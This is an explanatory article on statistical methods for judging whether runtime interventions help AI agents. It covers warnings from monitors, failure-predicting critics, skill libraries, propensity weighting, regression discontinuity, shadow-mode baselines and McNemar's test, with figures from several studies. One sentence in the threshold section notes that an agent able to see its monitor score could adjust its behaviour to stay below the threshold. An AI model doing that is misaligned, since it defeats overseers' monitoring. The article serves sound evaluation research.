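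Lee argues that straying from the usual tools causes failure, since the runs differ only because of chance in the model's sampling. Chance does explain why the runs differ, but they differ in more than the choice of tools. For example, an agent that misreads a file may then use unusual tools and fail, even if the tools do no harm. The gap in scores was clear only in the last quarter of the runs, which fits Lee's account of gradual drift but also fits agents trying unusual tools once they are in trouble.

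The score also partly measures the outcome. In one of Lee's examples, the usual tools include the one that writes the required file, so a run that fails without writing the file scores lower. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could explain both a higher score and success, and proposes an experiment to test this.

Lee also estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this rather than testing it, and assumed that restarted runs would score as highly as successful ones. But a restart is just another attempt, and 763 of the 1,545 runs over the 515 combinations succeeded, or 49.4%. If restarted runs succeeded at that rate, the gain would be about 4.5 percentage points instead of 8.8.

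These comparisons use only a minority of the data. Lee's 515 combinations are 22.5% of the total, since most models failed a given task every time. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), 28.0% of combinations had mixed results within three attempts. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 never, which left 45 (30%) with mixed results.

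An analyst evaluating an intervention needs tasks on which some runs got the intervention and others didn't, and should keep those tasks even when all their runs succeeded or all failed. Suppose a warning raises success by 10 percentage points on a quarter of tasks and makes no difference to the rest, where the agent always succeeds or always fails. The average effect is 2.5 points, but an analyst who drops the tasks with uniform results will report 10.

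### Do reading and testing lead to success?

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the length of a run is an ambiguous sign of failure and that its structure is a better one. Across their 19 agents, the share of tasks solved correlated positively with the number of steps before the first edit (+0.68) and the share of steps spent on validation, such as running tests (+0.50). It correlated negatively with the share of the first ten steps spent on edits (−0.78).

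These correlations don't control for the agent's ability, and neither did the comparison of different agents on the same task. The agent using Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of tasks. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, took about nine steps before its first edit and solved more than 78%. A better model may both read more and write better code, even if the reading contributes little. In the same paper, changing the model changed the success rate by up to 51.5 points among agents using the SWE-agent scaffold.

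Habit is hard to separate from ability in these data. Agents kept to much the same habits whether a task needed a small change or a large one, so there is little variation within each agent to study. Claude 4 Sonnet appears in both the SWE-agent and OpenHands scaffolds, but its runs averaged 18.2 validation actions in one and 20.0 in the other, a difference too small to reveal much. One agent, which used a Doubao model, was an exception to the overall pattern, spending 0.1% of its steps on validation and solving 78.5% of tasks.

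Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, matched agents on success rate and compared their behavior. They found 60 pairs that used the same scaffold but different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as the number of actions and how often they ran tests. When the researchers split one agent's runs in half, the halves differed that much only 6.4% of the time.

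Agents can work very differently and do equally well. Equal success rates don't show that testing is useless, because a weaker model may test more to make up for its mistakes, and the agents may solve different tasks. Measuring what testing contributes requires an experiment that varies how much the same model tests.

### Stratification, matching and weighting

Analysts can adjust for a recorded cause such as difficulty in several ways, which the 1,000-run example can illustrate. A monitoring rule sent a warning in 40 of 800 easy runs and 160 of 200 hard ones. Warned runs succeeded 43% of the time and unwarned runs 86.5%, even though the warning raised the success rate of the runs that got it by 9 percentage points.

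Stratification by difficulty gives a difference of +5 points on easy tasks and +10 on hard ones. The analyst then averages these differences, and the choice of weights determines which question the average answers. Weighting by the number of warned runs gives the effect on triggered runs:

(40 × 5 + 160 × 10) / 200 = 9.

Weighting by all runs gives (800 × 5 + 200 × 10) / 1,000 = 6, which is the effect of sending the warning in every run.

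Stratification becomes impractical with many variables, because most groups will contain too few runs. The propensity score reduces the variables to one number, e, the probability that a run gets the intervention given what the log recorded beforehand. In the example, e is 0.05 for easy runs and 0.80 for hard ones. An analyst can estimate e with a statistical model that predicts from those records whether the trigger fires. Among runs with the same e, those with and without the intervention should on average match on the recorded variables, and the analyst should check that they do.

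Matching pairs each warned run with an unwarned run that has a similar e. There are 760 unwarned easy runs to match with the 40 warned easy runs, but only 40 unwarned hard runs to match with the 160 warned hard runs. The analyst must therefore use each unwarned hard run about four times, or drop most of the warned hard runs and estimate the effect for a different mix of runs.

Inverse weighting keeps all the runs but counts some more than others. To estimate the effect on triggered runs, the analyst gives each warned run a weight of 1 and each unwarned run a weight of e/(1 − e). An unwarned run therefore gets a weight of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526, if it is easy and 0.80/0.20, or 4, if it is hard.

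| Unwarned runs | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 760 | 0.0526 | 40 | 36 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 160 | 32 |

The weighted group has the same mix of tasks as the 200 warned runs. Its success rate is 68 out of 200, or 34%, so the effect is 43 − 34 = +9 points. To estimate the effect of a warning in every run, the analyst would weight warned runs by 1/e and unwarned runs by 1/(1 − e). The weighted success rates are then 82% and 76%, a difference of 6 points.

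The correct estimate of 9 points is still imprecise because it relies on only 40 unwarned hard runs for comparison with 160 warned ones. One more success among those 40 would cut the estimate to 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +20.5 points, so even with 1,000 logged runs, we can't rule out that the warning had no effect.

### Choosing a measure of difficulty

The invented table has only two levels of difficulty, recorded without error. On real tasks, patch size and estimated completion time can be poor measures of difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though each required changes to no more than ten lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that all 12 would take a developer less than an hour, and four of them less than 15 minutes. An analyst who stratified by these estimates would group tasks that no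 agent solved with easy ones.

Bai and colleagues found a modest rank correlation (0.32) between human estimates of task difficulty and the tokens that agents used. Comparing runs on the same task, or grouping tasks by how often the same agent solves them without the intervention, is better than relying on those estimates. The agent's own solve rate is also better than a leaderboard average, because a task can be easy for one model and hard for another.

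Adjustment also removes less bias when logged actions are hard to classify, because adjusting for an inaccurately measured cause leaves some of the confounding. Badertdinov and Golubev wrote software that labels each action in a run, and compared its labels with those that at least five of six language models agreed on. The labels matched for 82.4% of actions on the main type of operation, but for only 68.8% on the type of file change.

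### Rules that always fire and causes the log omits

Weighting requires runs both with and without the intervention in every recorded state. Automatic rules often fail this condition because they treat all runs in the same state alike. Weighting also requires a record of everything that influences both whether the intervention is triggered and the outcome. When people decide whether to intervene, they often rely on information that the log doesn't include.

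Suppose a rule sends a warning whenever the same command fails three times in a row. Every run with three failures gets the warning, so the probability of a warning, e, is 1 for those runs and the weight e/(1 − e) is undefined. A regression will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from runs with fewer failures, but the log contains nothing to check it against. The rule's one advantage is that it depends only on the number of failures, so no unrecorded cause can affect when it fires.

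People interrupt only some of the runs that look the same in the log, so the others can serve as comparisons. But people may be responding to something the log doesn't capture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Half were unrecoverable by about step 12, and half had shown an outward sign of the error by about step 16.

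A developer watching such a run might notice the mistake at step 8 and interrupt. An analyst who matched runs by their logged error messages would compare the interrupted run with a healthy run that had equally few messages. The interruption would look harmful because the analyst couldn't see the mistake that prompted it.

A partly random trigger can meet both conditions if the log records the randomization. If the software sends the warning in a random 80% of runs with three failures, the other 20% are the comparison group, and the analyst knows e without estimating it.

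### Adjusting for what happens after the intervention

Analysts should adjust only for what happened before the intervention, since adjusting for its consequences can hide its effect. Suppose a warning on hard tasks works entirely by prompting agents to run tests. Agents succeed 40% of the time when they run tests and 10% when they don't. Without the warning, a third of agents run tests, and 20% succeed overall. With it, two-thirds run tests, and 30% succeed overall. Comparing only agents that ran tests, or only those that didn't, would show no effect from the warning.

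The warning therefore raises success by 10 points. But 40% of runs with testing and 10% of runs without testing succeed, whether or not the warning is present. An analyst who adjusts for testing will conclude that the warning has no effect. Adjusting for the total number of errors or files changed can hide the effect in the same way if the warning influences them.

Repeated interventions make it harder to avoid adjusting for something an intervention has affected. Suppose the software can send a warning at step 10 and another at step 20, and is more likely to send the later one if the agent has made many errors. Errors between steps 10 and 20 influence both whether the agent gets the later warning and whether the run succeeds, so the analyst needs to adjust for them to estimate the later warning's effect. But the earlier warning may have prevented some of those errors, so adjusting for them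 hides part of the earlier warning's effect.

The epidemiologist James Robins developed marginal structural models for this problem. At each check, the analyst estimates the probability of the decision the software made, given everything recorded up to then. The run's weight is 1 divided by the product of these probabilities. For example, a run might get a warning at step 10, when the probability of a warning was 0.2, and no warning at step 20, when the probability of no warning was 0.5. Its weight is then 1/(0.2 × 0.5), or 10.

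In the weighted data, earlier errors no longer predict which runs get the later warning. The analyst can compare sequences of warnings without holding the number of errors fixed, so the earlier warning's estimated effect still includes the benefit of preventing errors. The method requires comparison runs at every check and a record of every common cause. The weights can also become very large, and a few runs can then determine the result. For example, a run that passes 20 checks, each with a probability of 0.5, has a weight of more than a million.

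### Comparing runs near a threshold

When a rule always fires above a threshold, weighting is impossible, but regression discontinuity can still be used to compare runs just above and just below the threshold. Suppose a monitor gives each run a trouble score from 0 to 100 at step 30 and sends a warning if the score is 70 or more. Runs that score 69 and 70 should be nearly alike except for the warning, so a sudden change in the success rate at 70 is good evidence of the warning's effect.

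To estimate the warning's effect, the analyst fits a line to the runs on each side of the threshold and compares the two lines at the threshold. Suppose the success rate without a warning is 110 minus the score, in percent, and runs that score 70 or more get a warning that adds 8 percentage points. At a score of 70, the line for unwarned runs reaches 40% and the line for warned runs starts at 48%, which gives the correct effect of 8 points. Comparing average success rates instead would make the warning look slightly harmful, because runs that score 60 to 69 succeed 45.5% of the time on average and runs that score 70 to 79 succeed 43.5% of the time.

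The comparison fails if something else also changes at 70, such as a switch to a stronger model. It also fails if the agent can see its score and adjust its behaviour to stay below the threshold. Rules based on counts are less suitable than fine-grained scores, because a run with three repeated failures may be going much worse than a run with two.

Classifying runs by their score at a fixed step avoids two problems that would arise from using their highest score at any point. Longer runs would have more chances to cross the threshold, and some scores would come from after the warning.

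The result applies only to runs near the threshold, so it can help a team decide whether to lower the threshold from 70 to 68, but not whether to warn every run. Reliably detecting an 8-percentage-point difference between two groups near 45% takes about 600 runs in each group, all with scores close to 70.

### How strong would an unlogged cause have to be?

An analyst usually can't show that the log contains every common cause, but can work out how strong a missing one would have to be to explain the result. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does this for a ratio of success rates. For a ratio R greater than 1, it is

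E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

The weighted comparison gave success rates of 43% and 34%, so R is 1.26 and E is 1.84. An unlogged condition could explain away the whole benefit if it were 1.84 times as common in warned runs as in comparable unwarned runs and also made success 1.84 times as likely. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

Whether 1.84 is reassuring depends on what the log might have missed. Suppose an analyst had no record of difficulty and concluded from the raw rates that warnings were harmful. Unwarned runs succeeded 2.01 times as often as warned runs, which gives an E-value of 3.44. Difficulty exceeds that threshold, since hard tasks were 16 times as common among warned runs and unwarned agents succeeded 4.5 times as often on easy tasks as on hard ones.

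The E-value also does not account for chance, so analysts calculate a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. In the 1,000-run example, the interval includes no effect, so the second E-value is 1, the lowest possible value, meaning that chance could explain the result without any unmeasured confounder. With ten times as many runs and the same success rates, the second E-value would be about 1.5.

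### What a log has to record

These methods need details that ordinary logs often omit and analysts usually can't reconstruct later. The most important is a record of every time the trigger checked a run, including the times it didn't fire. Without this record, analysts can't find comparable unwarned runs or plot success against the trigger's score.

| What to record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
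| Task, model version, prompt, tools, budget and attempt number | To compare repeated runs with the same task setup |
| Each check by the trigger, with its step, inputs, score and decision | To estimate propensity scores and find runs near the threshold |
| The trigger's rule and threshold, and the date of any change | To avoid mixing runs that had different chances of an intervention |
| The probability of intervening, if chance plays a part | To calculate exact weights |
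| What a person had seen, and their reason for interrupting or letting the run continue | To reduce confounding from unrecorded causes |
| The order of events around the intervention | To adjust only for what came before it |
| The outcome of every run, including crashes and abandoned runs | To avoid comparing only the runs that finished |

Public leaderboards rarely provide all of this. The runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied came from submissions made at different times, so differences between agents may partly reflect changes in outside services or in the benchmark's software. They also had only one run per agent on each task, so they couldn't tell a consistent failure from an unlucky one.

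## Matched baselines from the same task setup

An evaluator who adjusts old logs can only use the comparison runs they happen to contain. In the 1,000-run example, only 40 unwarned runs were on hard tasks. The evaluator can instead repeat every task setup from the intervention runs with the intervention switched off, then compare the success rates. These new runs are a matched baseline. Both groups contain the same tasks, so neither difficulty nor anything else fixed before a run starts can distort the comparison, even if the log omits it.

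### What has to be the same

| What differs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version | The intervention gets the credit, or the blame, for changes in the model. |
| Prompt | An unrelated change in wording can alter the agent's plan from the first step. |
| Tools | An agent may do better because of a new tool that has nothing to do with the intervention. |
| Step budget | An agent with more steps may succeed because it has more time. |
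| Starting state | Files left over from an earlier run can contain part of the answer or break the task. |
| Date of run | Websites, software packages and outside services change, so an old baseline may come from an easier or harder version of the task. |

The baseline's prompt and tools can differ from the intervention's if the difference is part of the intervention. A search tool needs a description in the prompt, so the baseline should lack both the tool and its description. But if a developer tidies up the rest of the prompt while adding the tool, the baseline needs those other edits too.

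The hardware also has to match. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration can shift coding benchmark scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, followed Anthropic's method when they revised the benchmark for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts than version 3.0, and some of its tasks have changed, so a baseline from one version can't be used to judge an intervention tested on the other.

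The right step budget is less obvious when the intervention itself uses up steps. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) discusses an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues on methods for augmenting web agents as they work. When the researchers let the plain agent take 15 steps instead of 10 and also trimmed its page descriptions, the advantage of the augmented agents often disappeared. Zhang points out that this doesn't invalidate the comparison at 10 steps. A team deciding whether to switch on an augmentation needs to know the effect of the whole package, including its extra cost, while a team with a fixed amount to spend needs to know whether spending the same money on extra steps would help more.

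### How many baseline runs to make

One baseline run per setup is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but it gives little information about any particular task. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations-research problems, includes three runs of one agent with the same setup on 107 tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. On the other 33, a single baseline run could have succeeded or failed by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, with one model solving 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times.

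Extra runs also make the average more precise. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of 200 tasks, with or without the intervention. With one run per task in each group, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points. Three more baseline runs per task reduce it to about 4 points, and four runs per task in both groups reduce it to 2.5.

A few runs per task are still not enough to identify which tasks an intervention harms. Zhang imagines an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task and an intervention that has no effect on it. With three runs per task in each group, the agent will appear to do worse with the intervention on about 34% of the tasks. Testing more tasks makes that figure more stable but doesn't lower it.

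An evaluator who uses baseline runs to choose tasks, such as those the agent failed, should make fresh baseline runs for the comparison. Otherwise regression to the mean will make a useless intervention look good.

### Agents that look up written skills

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, used matched baselines to test whether agents benefit from looking up skills, which are short written procedures much like Bob's lessons. In their experiment, the agent decides whether to look one up from a library of nine, on topics such as binary search and handling empty inputs. They tested 17 models on short Python tasks from the benchmark MBPP+, in three samples, or partitions, of 80 tasks each.

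Each model attempted every task with and without access to the library. In the run with access, it had a search tool that returned the full text of the three best-matching skills, and it could search up to three times. In the run without access, the prompt left out the tool and the two sentences about it. Both runs used the same random seed and sampling settings.

Cho and Park compare three measures. The retrieval lift uses only the runs with access, and subtracts the success rate on tasks where the agent skipped retrieval from the rate on tasks where it retrieved a skill. The effect on all tasks is the success rate with access minus the rate without it. The effect on retrieved tasks is the same difference, but only for tasks on which the run with access retrieved a skill. The two effects are linked by an identity:

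effect on all tasks = (share retrieved × effect on retrieved tasks) + (share skipped × effect on skipped tasks)

For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite retrieved skills on 196 of the 240 tasks in the three partitions. It solved 35 fewer of those 196 with access than without (−17.9 points) and, by subtraction, 8 fewer of the other 44 (−18.2 points). The effect on all tasks is therefore

(196/240) × (−17.9) + (44/240) × (−18.2) = −17.9.

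The retrieval lift often had a different sign from the effect on retrieved tasks. The table gives both for five of the models, in percentage points. Each cell lists the values for the first, second and third partitions, in that order.

| Model | Retrieval lift | Effect on retrieved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +31.6, −11.5, +46.2 | −9.1, −15.4, −23.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +69.8, +44.2, +60.0 | +4.2, −2.0, +7.5 |
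| Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite | +6.2, +16.2, +4.4 | −15.6, −15.9, −22.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −27.2, +10.8, −37.9 | −22.5, −9.0, −45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.1, −21.1, −27.1 | +7.0, 0.0, +3.7 |

Cho and Park had enough data to compare the sign of the lift with the sign of the effect on retrieved tasks in 39 combinations of model and partition, and the signs were opposite in 14. In ten of these, the lift was positive and the effect was negative. The reverse was true in the other four, so the lift doesn't always make retrieval look better than it is.

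The lift can mislead for two reasons. Like the raw gap between warned and unwarned runs, it can be broken into parts: the difference in baseline success between retrieved and skipped tasks, plus the effect on retrieved tasks, minus the effect on skipped tasks. Llama's 69.8-point lift could arise because the model retrieved skills for tasks it could already solve, or because having the tool hurt it on tasks where it retrieved nothing. Cho and Park emphasize the baseline difference, which they found to be substantial for many models.

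Some of these numbers are based on very few tasks. DeepSeek retrieved skills on 77 of the 80 tasks in the first partition, so its lift compares 77 tasks with 3. The published figures imply that it solved 50 of the 77 and 1 of the 3. If it had solved one more of the 3, the lift would have been about −2 instead of +31.6. DeepSeek's effect of −9.1 on retrieved tasks comes from 3 rescues and 10 harms, a split that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Llama's +4.2 appears to be a net gain of 2 tasks out of 48.

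Other losses are too large for chance to explain. In the third partition, DeepSeek had 1 rescue and 19 harms. Llama had 3 rescues and 42 harms on the 99 maths problems where it retrieved a skill.

The size of the effect also depends on the setup. When Cho and Park reran the first partition with one skill returned per search, DeepSeek's effect on retrieved tasks was −24.7 points. With five skills it was −9.1 points, the same as in the original run with three. Most of the 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, the models ran with reasoning switched off, and each task needed a single short answer. The results may be quite different for newer agents on long tasks.

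### A search tool that returns nothing

To test whether bad advice in the skills could explain the negative effects, Cho and Park changed what the search tool returned to DeepSeek and Gemini. The table shows the effect of access on all tasks, in percentage points.

| What a search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| The usual skills | −15.8 | −17.9 |
| Nothing | −10.0 | −15.4 |
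| Filler text | −10.8 | −7.1 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Misleading skills | −9.6 | −17.5 |

Success fell by 10.0 and 15.4 points even when the tool returned nothing, so much of the loss seems to come from having the tool or trying to use it rather than from reading a skill. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for the usual skills pool three partitions, while the others come from running a single partition three times. On shared tasks, DeepSeek's effect on retrieved tasks was no worse with the usual skills than with filler text. Gemini's was worse by 3.8 to 14.0 points, but only one of its three differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

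Cho and Park also used GPT-5.5 to label the 85 harms that followed a retrieval by either model. It labeled 58 of them as showing no sign that the answer had used the skill. Human annotators who checked a sample often disagreed with GPT-5.5's exact label, but 84% of the time they agreed with it on whether the agent had engaged with the skill at all.

Access to skills doesn't always hurt performance. *EconSkills* (2026) tested a web agent on 360 tasks involving live economic data. The agent solved 28.1% without skills and 28.3% with five skills retrieved from a library, but only 11.4% with the whole library of 50 skills in its context. The five retrieved skills raised its success rate from 44.0% to 48.0% on the 150 tasks for which the library had a closely related skill, but a small loss on the other 210 nearly cancelled that gain.

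That breakdown is fair because whether the library has a related skill is settled before the run starts, so each group of tasks has its own matched baseline. Dividing tasks by what the agent did during the run, such as retrieving a skill, doesn't guarantee a matched baseline for each group.

### When the intervention fires on runs in trouble

Matching on the task setup can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent makes many runs of a single task, and half of them hit trouble. The runs in trouble succeed 10% of the time and the others 90%, so the task's baseline success rate is 50%. Now suppose the agent gets a message whenever a run hits trouble, and the message raises success in those runs from 10% to 30%. Comparing the runs that got the message with the task's baseline would suggest that it lowered success by 20 percentage points, when it actually raised success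 by 20.

The message raises success in the triggered runs by 20 points, from 10% to 30%, but an evaluator who compares those runs with the task's 50% baseline will conclude that it lowers success by 20 points. The task, model, prompt, tools and budget are identical, but every triggered run was in trouble and only half the baseline runs were. More baseline runs would make the 50% estimate more precise without removing this bias.

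Zhang gives a formula for the error. If the baseline runs are independent of the runs with the message, the comparison is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect on this task of having the message available, which is 60% − 50%, or +10 points. The second is the difference between triggered runs and all runs with the message available, which is 30% − 60%, or −30 points. The total is −20 points.

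The error can also make an intervention look better than it is. In another of Zhang's examples, an agent succeeds half the time whether or not it can retrieve skills, but it retrieves one only in runs that would have succeeded anyway. All the runs in which it retrieves a skill succeed, compared with 50% of the baseline runs, so a useless skill appears to add 50 percentage points to the success rate.

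### Logging the trigger in shadow mode

The most direct fix is to run the trigger in the baseline too, in shadow mode, which logs when the trigger would have fired but sends no message. The evaluator can then compare the triggered runs (30%) with the baseline runs that would have triggered (10%), which gives the correct effect of +20 points. Meta's test of guidance for coding agents used this setup, with detection but no guidance in some runs.

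Advertisers face the same problem, since people who see an ad may be people who would have bought the product anyway. In *Ghost Ads*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) randomly divided users into a group that could see an ad and a control group that couldn't. The advertising platform ran simulated auctions for the control group and logged when it would have shown them the ad. The researchers could then compare people who saw the ad with people in the control group who would have seen it. Using a version of this method, they found that ads aimed at people who had already looked at a retailer's products raised purchases by about 11%.

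That version also handles ads that a website rejects after the platform has chosen them. In both groups, the platform logs its intention to show the ad before it learns whether the website will accept it. An evaluator of agents should likewise compare all runs in which the trigger fired, including any in which a technical fault blocked the message. The comparison should start from the first time the trigger fires in each run, because the message may affect whether the trigger fires again.

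Shadow mode also requires the trigger to fire in the same kinds of run in both groups. If the prompt tells only one group that help is available, those agents may take more risks and get into trouble more often. Comparing how often the trigger fires in each group is a useful check, since a difference is a clear warning of this problem. The runs may still differ even if the rates match. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), a paper on online experiments, describes running a check of this kind before restricting an analysis to triggered units.

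Shadow mode is harder to use when the agent itself decides when to search, because an agent without a search tool can't show when it would have searched. The evaluator could give both groups the tool and have it return nothing in the baseline. All the agents would have the same information until their first search, so the evaluator could compare the runs in each group that searched. This would measure the effect of the skills against an empty result, but not the effect of having the tool. Cho and Park's test with an empty library comes close to this design, but they compared those runs with runs that had no tool.

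### Dividing the all-runs comparison by the trigger rate

If the baseline didn't log the trigger, the all-runs comparison offers another repair. In the example, 60% of runs succeed with the message available and 50% without it. The message fired in half the runs, so the effect on triggered runs is

(60% − 50%) / 0.5 = +20 points.

This division assumes that making the message available has no effect in runs where it isn't triggered. Suppose that knowing help is available makes the agent slightly careless, so that runs without trouble succeed 86% of the time instead of 90%. Overall success with the message available is then 58%, and the division gives +16 points.

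The error grows as the trigger becomes rarer. If the message fires in 5% of runs and lowers success by 1 point in the other 95%, the estimate will be 19 points too low, so a true effect of +20 points will appear as +1.

Even when the assumption holds, the division is less precise than shadow mode because the untriggered runs add only noise. With 1,000 runs in each group, the standard error in the example is about 2.4 points with shadow mode and 4.4 with the division. The gap is larger for rarer triggers. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) notes that when 5% of users trigger, analysing only those users cuts the variance of the estimated overall effect by a factor of about 20. It also proposes a method for experiments that record the trigger only in the treatment group, and reports that this method can be as precise as an analysis with full records.

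The assumption is most plausible for a silent monitor that the agent has no information about, and much less plausible for skills. In Cho and Park's maths test, Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill, but its success rate was 65.8 points lower with access to the skill library than without it. Gemini also lost about 18 points on programming tasks where it retrieved nothing, which suggests that access can do harm without retrieval. Dividing the overall effect of access on Gemini, −17.9 points, by its retrieval rate of 82% would give about −22 points. This estimate would wrongly attribute to retrieval the losses on tasks without it.

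*The Regression Tax* (2026) reports 553 rescues and 324 harms after agents gained access to skills. Some of the harms happened in runs where the agent never opened a skill, and the paper suggests that the skill descriptions in the prompt alone can change an agent's behaviour. But Zhang notes that the study ran each condition only once per task and didn't test the descriptions alone. Some of those harms may therefore be due to chance.

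### What remains of the skills study

DeepSeek's choice of when to retrieve skills has little influence on the estimated effect, because it retrieved them on 233 of 240 programming tasks. The effect is −15.9 on the tasks where it retrieved skills and −15.8 on all tasks. The second figure includes every task, whether or not the agent retrieved a skill, so it is good evidence that access to this library harmed DeepSeek on these tasks.

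The measured effect on tasks where the model retrieved a skill is less reliable for models like Llama that retrieved on only some tasks. A model may retrieve a skill in one run of a task but not in another, and the reason may be related to how the run is going. These agents could search before writing any code, so problems probably had less time to build up than in a long run. But a model may be more likely to search when it has already misread the task.

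Zhang explains that using the same random seed for both runs could cancel some of the selection error, but nobody knows how much, because the two prompts differ. Cho and Park call the effect on retrieved tasks unconfounded when they introduce it, but acknowledge in their limitations that it is not an unbiased causal effect. Their results show that access to skills can hurt and that the retrieval lift is a poor guide to the effect of access, but not that reading the skills caused the harm. To test that, an evaluator would need to compare runs from the exact point at which the agent retrieves a skill, with and without the skill's text.

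### Rescues, harms and McNemar's test

When each task has one run with the intervention and one without, the difference in success rates depends only on the tasks whose results changed. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 tasks and finds 30 rescues, 12 harms and 158 tasks with the same result both times. The effect is (30 − 12)/200, or +9 points. If r is the number of rescues, h the number of harms and n the number of tasks, the standard error is

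√(r + h − (r − h)²/n) / n = √(42 − 1.62) / 200,

which is about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about +3 to +15 points.

Ignoring the pairing would give a less precise answer. If the success rates were 50% without the intervention and 59% with it, treating the two sets of runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of about 5 points, and the confidence interval for the difference would include zero. Pairing helps because a task that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other, and subtracting the results removes this shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors wherever practical when two models answer the same questions.

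McNemar's test checks whether the rescues outnumber the harms by more than chance would explain. It excludes the 158 tasks with the same result both times. If the intervention made no difference to the success rate, each of the other 42 tasks would be equally likely to be a rescue or a harm. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, would then be about 0.008.

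When many results changed, analysts can approximate the probability by comparing (r − h)²/(r + h), which is 7.7 here, to a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates the exact probability when fewer than 25 results changed, and otherwise uses the approximation with a small correction.

The exact version of McNemar's test matters for small samples. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, 8 rescues and 1 harm. The difference is 35 percentage points, but it depends on only nine tasks, and the exact p-value is about 0.04.

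If there are several runs per task, the analyst should average each task's results separately with and without the intervention, take the difference, and calculate the standard error from how these differences vary between tasks. Five runs on each of 200 tasks should not be treated as 1,000 independent pairs. Some rescues and harms will occur by chance even if the intervention does nothing, so their counts should be interpreted with care.

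McNemar's test can't detect a biased comparison. Suppose the evaluator in the half-in-trouble example pairs 200 triggered runs with 200 ordinary baseline runs. The expected result is 30 rescues and 70 harms, with a p-value below 0.001. This would look like strong evidence that the message was harmful, even though it had raised success in the triggered runs from 10% to 30%.

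## Controlled trials of interventions during a run

A matched baseline holds the task setup fixed, but the trigger still selects runs based on what happens after the first step. In a controlled trial, the evaluator decides which runs can get the intervention, so trouble during a run can't influence that decision. The evaluator can either switch the intervention on or off for a whole run before it starts, or wait until the trigger fires and then decide at random whether to intervene.

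In a 15-day test at Meta, Nanda and colleagues split live traffic in advance and made guidance available to coding agents in only one half. The half with guidance had fewer failed tool calls, used fewer tokens per session and needed fewer interventions by engineers, and all three differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than the 90% recovery rate, which had no control group, but none of the three measures shows whether the agent completed the task correctly.

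### A critic that watches for failure

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), of the company Writer, tested an intervention triggered by a critic, a small language model that reads a run in progress and estimates how likely the run is to fail. On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen example from a failing run would get a higher risk score than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

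When the critic put the risk of failure above 60%, the software responded in one of two ways. The rollback version undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The warning version let the action go ahead but sent the agent a message saying that the action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tried each version with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted for overconfidence, for a total of four variants. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and 3 interventions.

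The trial tested agents based on three models on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts; 30 general-assistant tasks from GAIA; and 202 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. Each condition was run two or three times. The table shows average success rates in percent, with the last column in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant | Change with best variant |
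|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 | +1.1 |
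| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 | +0.5 |

These comparisons include all runs, so the critic's choice of runs can't bias them. MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are far too large to be due to chance.

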